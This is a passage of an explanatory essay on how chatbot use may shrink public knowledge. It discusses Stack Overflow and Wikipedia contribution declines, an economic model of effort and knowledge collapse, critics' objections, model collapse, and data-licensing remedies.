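Chatbots affect encyclopedias less directly than question sites. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow, the site loses the question, which is itself a contribution. When someone reads a chatbot's summary instead of a Wikipedia article, Wikipedia usually loses only a visit, since most readers never edit. It would lose contributions later if fewer readers went on to become editors.

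Human traffic to Wikipedia fell by 8% over a year, according to Wikimedia data that PPC Land cites. Total traffic still rose, because traffic from crawlers, programs that automatically collect web pages, grew by more than human traffic fell. The loss of readers is therefore not visible in the total. Crawlers use Wikipedia's servers but don't correct mistakes or become editors.

Contributions to Wikipedia seem to have slowed on topics where chatbots are most useful. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found people read less and added less new writing on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute for an article. According to Han and colleagues, similar research showed that growth in views and edits stalled. These effects are much milder than what happened to Stack Overflow, and we cannot infer from an 8% loss of readers how many editors Wikipedia has lost, if any.

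### When better advice destroys shared knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues' model, introduced in the previous section, explains how this kind of loop could end in a complete collapse. In its simplest version, a decision succeeds only if the person is right about both the general knowledge and the particular case:

payoff = G(X) × G(Y) − cost of effort

X is the precision of the community's general knowledge, and Y is the precision of what the person knows about the case. G turns precision into the chance of being right. It is 0 at a precision of 0, 0.68 at 1 and 0.95 at 4, so each further gain in precision adds less. Y has three parts:

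Y = what the person already knows + what effort adds + what AI advice adds

A person's payoff does not include what their effort adds to general knowledge, because almost all of that benefit goes to others. AI advice raises Y, so extra effort improves their chances by less. If people then put in less effort, general knowledge, X, falls, and because G(X) multiplies G(Y), effort becomes even less worthwhile.

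Whether general knowledge disappears depends partly on how strongly people respond to changes in the benefit of extra effort, which economists measure as the elasticity of effort. With an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in that benefit reduces effort by about a third.

An elasticity of 4 is also the dividing line in this model. If the stock of general knowledge halves when very little is left, keeping it at the new level takes only a quarter as much effort as before. If the elasticity is 2, people's effort falls to half, which is more than enough, and the stock recovers. If it is 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, and the stock shrinks towards zero.

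A community with an elasticity above 4 can still keep its knowledge if it starts with enough of it and the AI advice is not too accurate. The table gives an example calculated from these equations and the previous section's equation for the shared stock. As in that section's example, the community without AI keeps a stock of 5 with a drift of 0.1. People start with a precision of 1 on their own cases, and their effort adds only slightly to it.

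| Precision added by AI advice | Long-run stock, elasticity 2 | Long-run stock, elasticity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 0 |

With an elasticity of 2, better advice gradually reduces the stock. With an elasticity of 5, the stock falls faster and then, between 0.4 and 0.5, can no longer hold steady at any level.

Moderately accurate AI advice can leave people better off because the improvement in their decisions outweighs the harm from losing general knowledge. Past a certain accuracy, the harm is greater. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a community can withstand more accurate AI if more people pool what they learn, but the benefit grows slowly. In very large communities, growing from 1 million people to 10 million helps about as much as growing from 10 million to 100 million.

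### What the critics say

Nobody has measured the elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) make this one of their main objections in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, and they expect the elasticity to vary widely between professions. Researchers can't estimate it from the fall in Stack Overflow questions, which shows where people asked for help, not how hard they thought. A programmer who works through a bug with a chatbot may learn as much as before but leave no public record.

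That objection weakens the case for a complete collapse, but shared knowledge can shrink even if people work as hard as ever. Suppose the community in the table keeps up its effort but publishes only a tenth of its findings. New published findings fall from 5 to 0.5, and the stock settles at 2 instead of 5. Stack Overflow's decline looks more like a drop in publishing than a loss of effort.

Kallel and El Louadi also point out that the reasoning may have moved to places that are harder to observe, such as company wikis. Knowledge in a company wiki is still shared with colleagues, though not with the public. Kallel and El Louadi suggest studying teams that receive AI tools at different times and counting contributions in many places at once. The counts would show whether a fall on one site is offset by a rise on others, which would mean people have moved, or whether contributions have fallen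 everywhere, which would mean the public supply has shrunk.

It is also unclear whether the lost questions mattered. Many may have repeated questions that already had answers, and losing those would have cut little from the archive. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates make up only about 3% of posts. That probably understates the overlap, because a question can differ in its details and still teach readers nothing new. Losses were also concentrated among easy questions on well-covered topics, which suggests that the site lost less new information than the raw count implies. But repetition does not easily explain the estimated 86% fall in advanced questions.

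New contributions could replace the old ones. AI can itself add to general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. Kallel and El Louadi criticise Acemoglu and colleagues for leaving this out of their main model, though an extension of the model includes it. In the extension, a steady supply of findings from AI prevents the stock of general knowledge from reaching zero, but the stock can still settle at a low level. AI could also help people share more, for example by turning a programmer's quick fix into clear documentation.

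One study of programmers suggests that this has not happened so far. *Coding Alone?* followed individual developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and work on code together. Developers' output became less closely linked to their participation in public reviews, comments and discussions. Contact across projects and with new people also declined, but less. The study measured participation rather than knowledge, so it doesn't show whether developers now share what they learn in some other way.

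The last step of the loop, in which AI advice eventually gets worse in fields that lack new public answers, is the least certain. Models kept getting better at programming while activity on Stack Overflow fell sharply, and they can also learn from documentation, from published code and from running programs to see whether they work. Overall progress could still hide a weakness with new tools. A fairer test would compare a model's advice on tools that appeared before 2022 with its advice on equally well-documented tools that appeared later and have few public questions.

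### Models trained on model output

AI models can also get worse by learning from text that other models wrote. Researchers call this model collapse, and it starts with the loss of rare information. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents. If a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 new documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. If none does, a second model trained only on those documents cannot learn the fact. Common facts survive much longer, so the output becomes more uniform with each generation.

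Kallel and El Louadi stress that this is a statistical problem, whereas the loop on Stack Overflow works through people's incentives. Models could decay by training on their own output even if people wrote as much as ever, and people could stop publishing what they learn even if every model trained only on human writing.

The remedies for model collapse do not give programmers a reason to post questions. Developers can slow collapse by keeping human text in the training data or by checking what the models produce. Acemoglu and colleagues note that checking works well in games and formal mathematics, where a program can verify a winning move or a valid proof. Checking everyday text is much harder. Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers within a week of ChatGPT's release, which may have helped keep AI text out of its archive, but the number of new questions kept falling.

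The two problems can still make each other worse. As people publish less, machine-written text makes up more of what is available for training.

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* uses "knowledge collapse" in a second sense, to mean a narrowing of what people know when they rely on AI output that stays close to the most common views. This could happen even if people kept producing as much as before, because they would read and repeat a smaller range of what was produced.

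### Paying for public knowledge

Some sites now charge AI companies for access to their users' writing. OpenAI made agreements with Stack Overflow and Reddit in 2024, and Stack Overflow sells access to its archive as training data. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had used Reddit's content without permission. PPC Land reports that Reddit earned $36 million from data licensing in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising.

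Licensing has not restored contributions to Stack Overflow. New questions fell by 73% in the year after the agreement with OpenAI. They might have fallen faster without it, but it gives users little reason to return, since the payments go to the company and a chatbot still answers a programmer's urgent question faster. Licensing can't explain why Reddit's users posted as much as before in the months after ChatGPT's release, because the agreement came later.

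Stack Overflow is also in a weak position to negotiate licensing deals. Anyone may reuse its users' posts if they give credit and share the result under the same terms. PPC Land argues that the site now receives too few new questions for them to have much value as data. If so, a site's licensing income falls as its need to attract contributors grows.

Paying people to write answers would be more direct. The writer in the previous section's example, who needed 80 readers to justify 4 units of effort, would need a payment worth 3 units if only 20 readers were left. Payment alone would not be enough, because Stack Overflow now lacks questions as well as answers.

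Kallel and El Louadi doubt that a cap on the accuracy of AI advice would work, because no company wants to make its own product worse and governments would struggle to agree on a limit and enforce it. They prefer making it easier to collect and share what people learn, which Acemoglu and colleagues' model also supports. Cornelißen recommends that programming teams write down any solution that took more than five minutes with an AI agent and ask questions about open-source software in the projects' public forums. These habits would put some private answers back where others can find them, but each programmer would still do the extra work mainly for other people's benefit.
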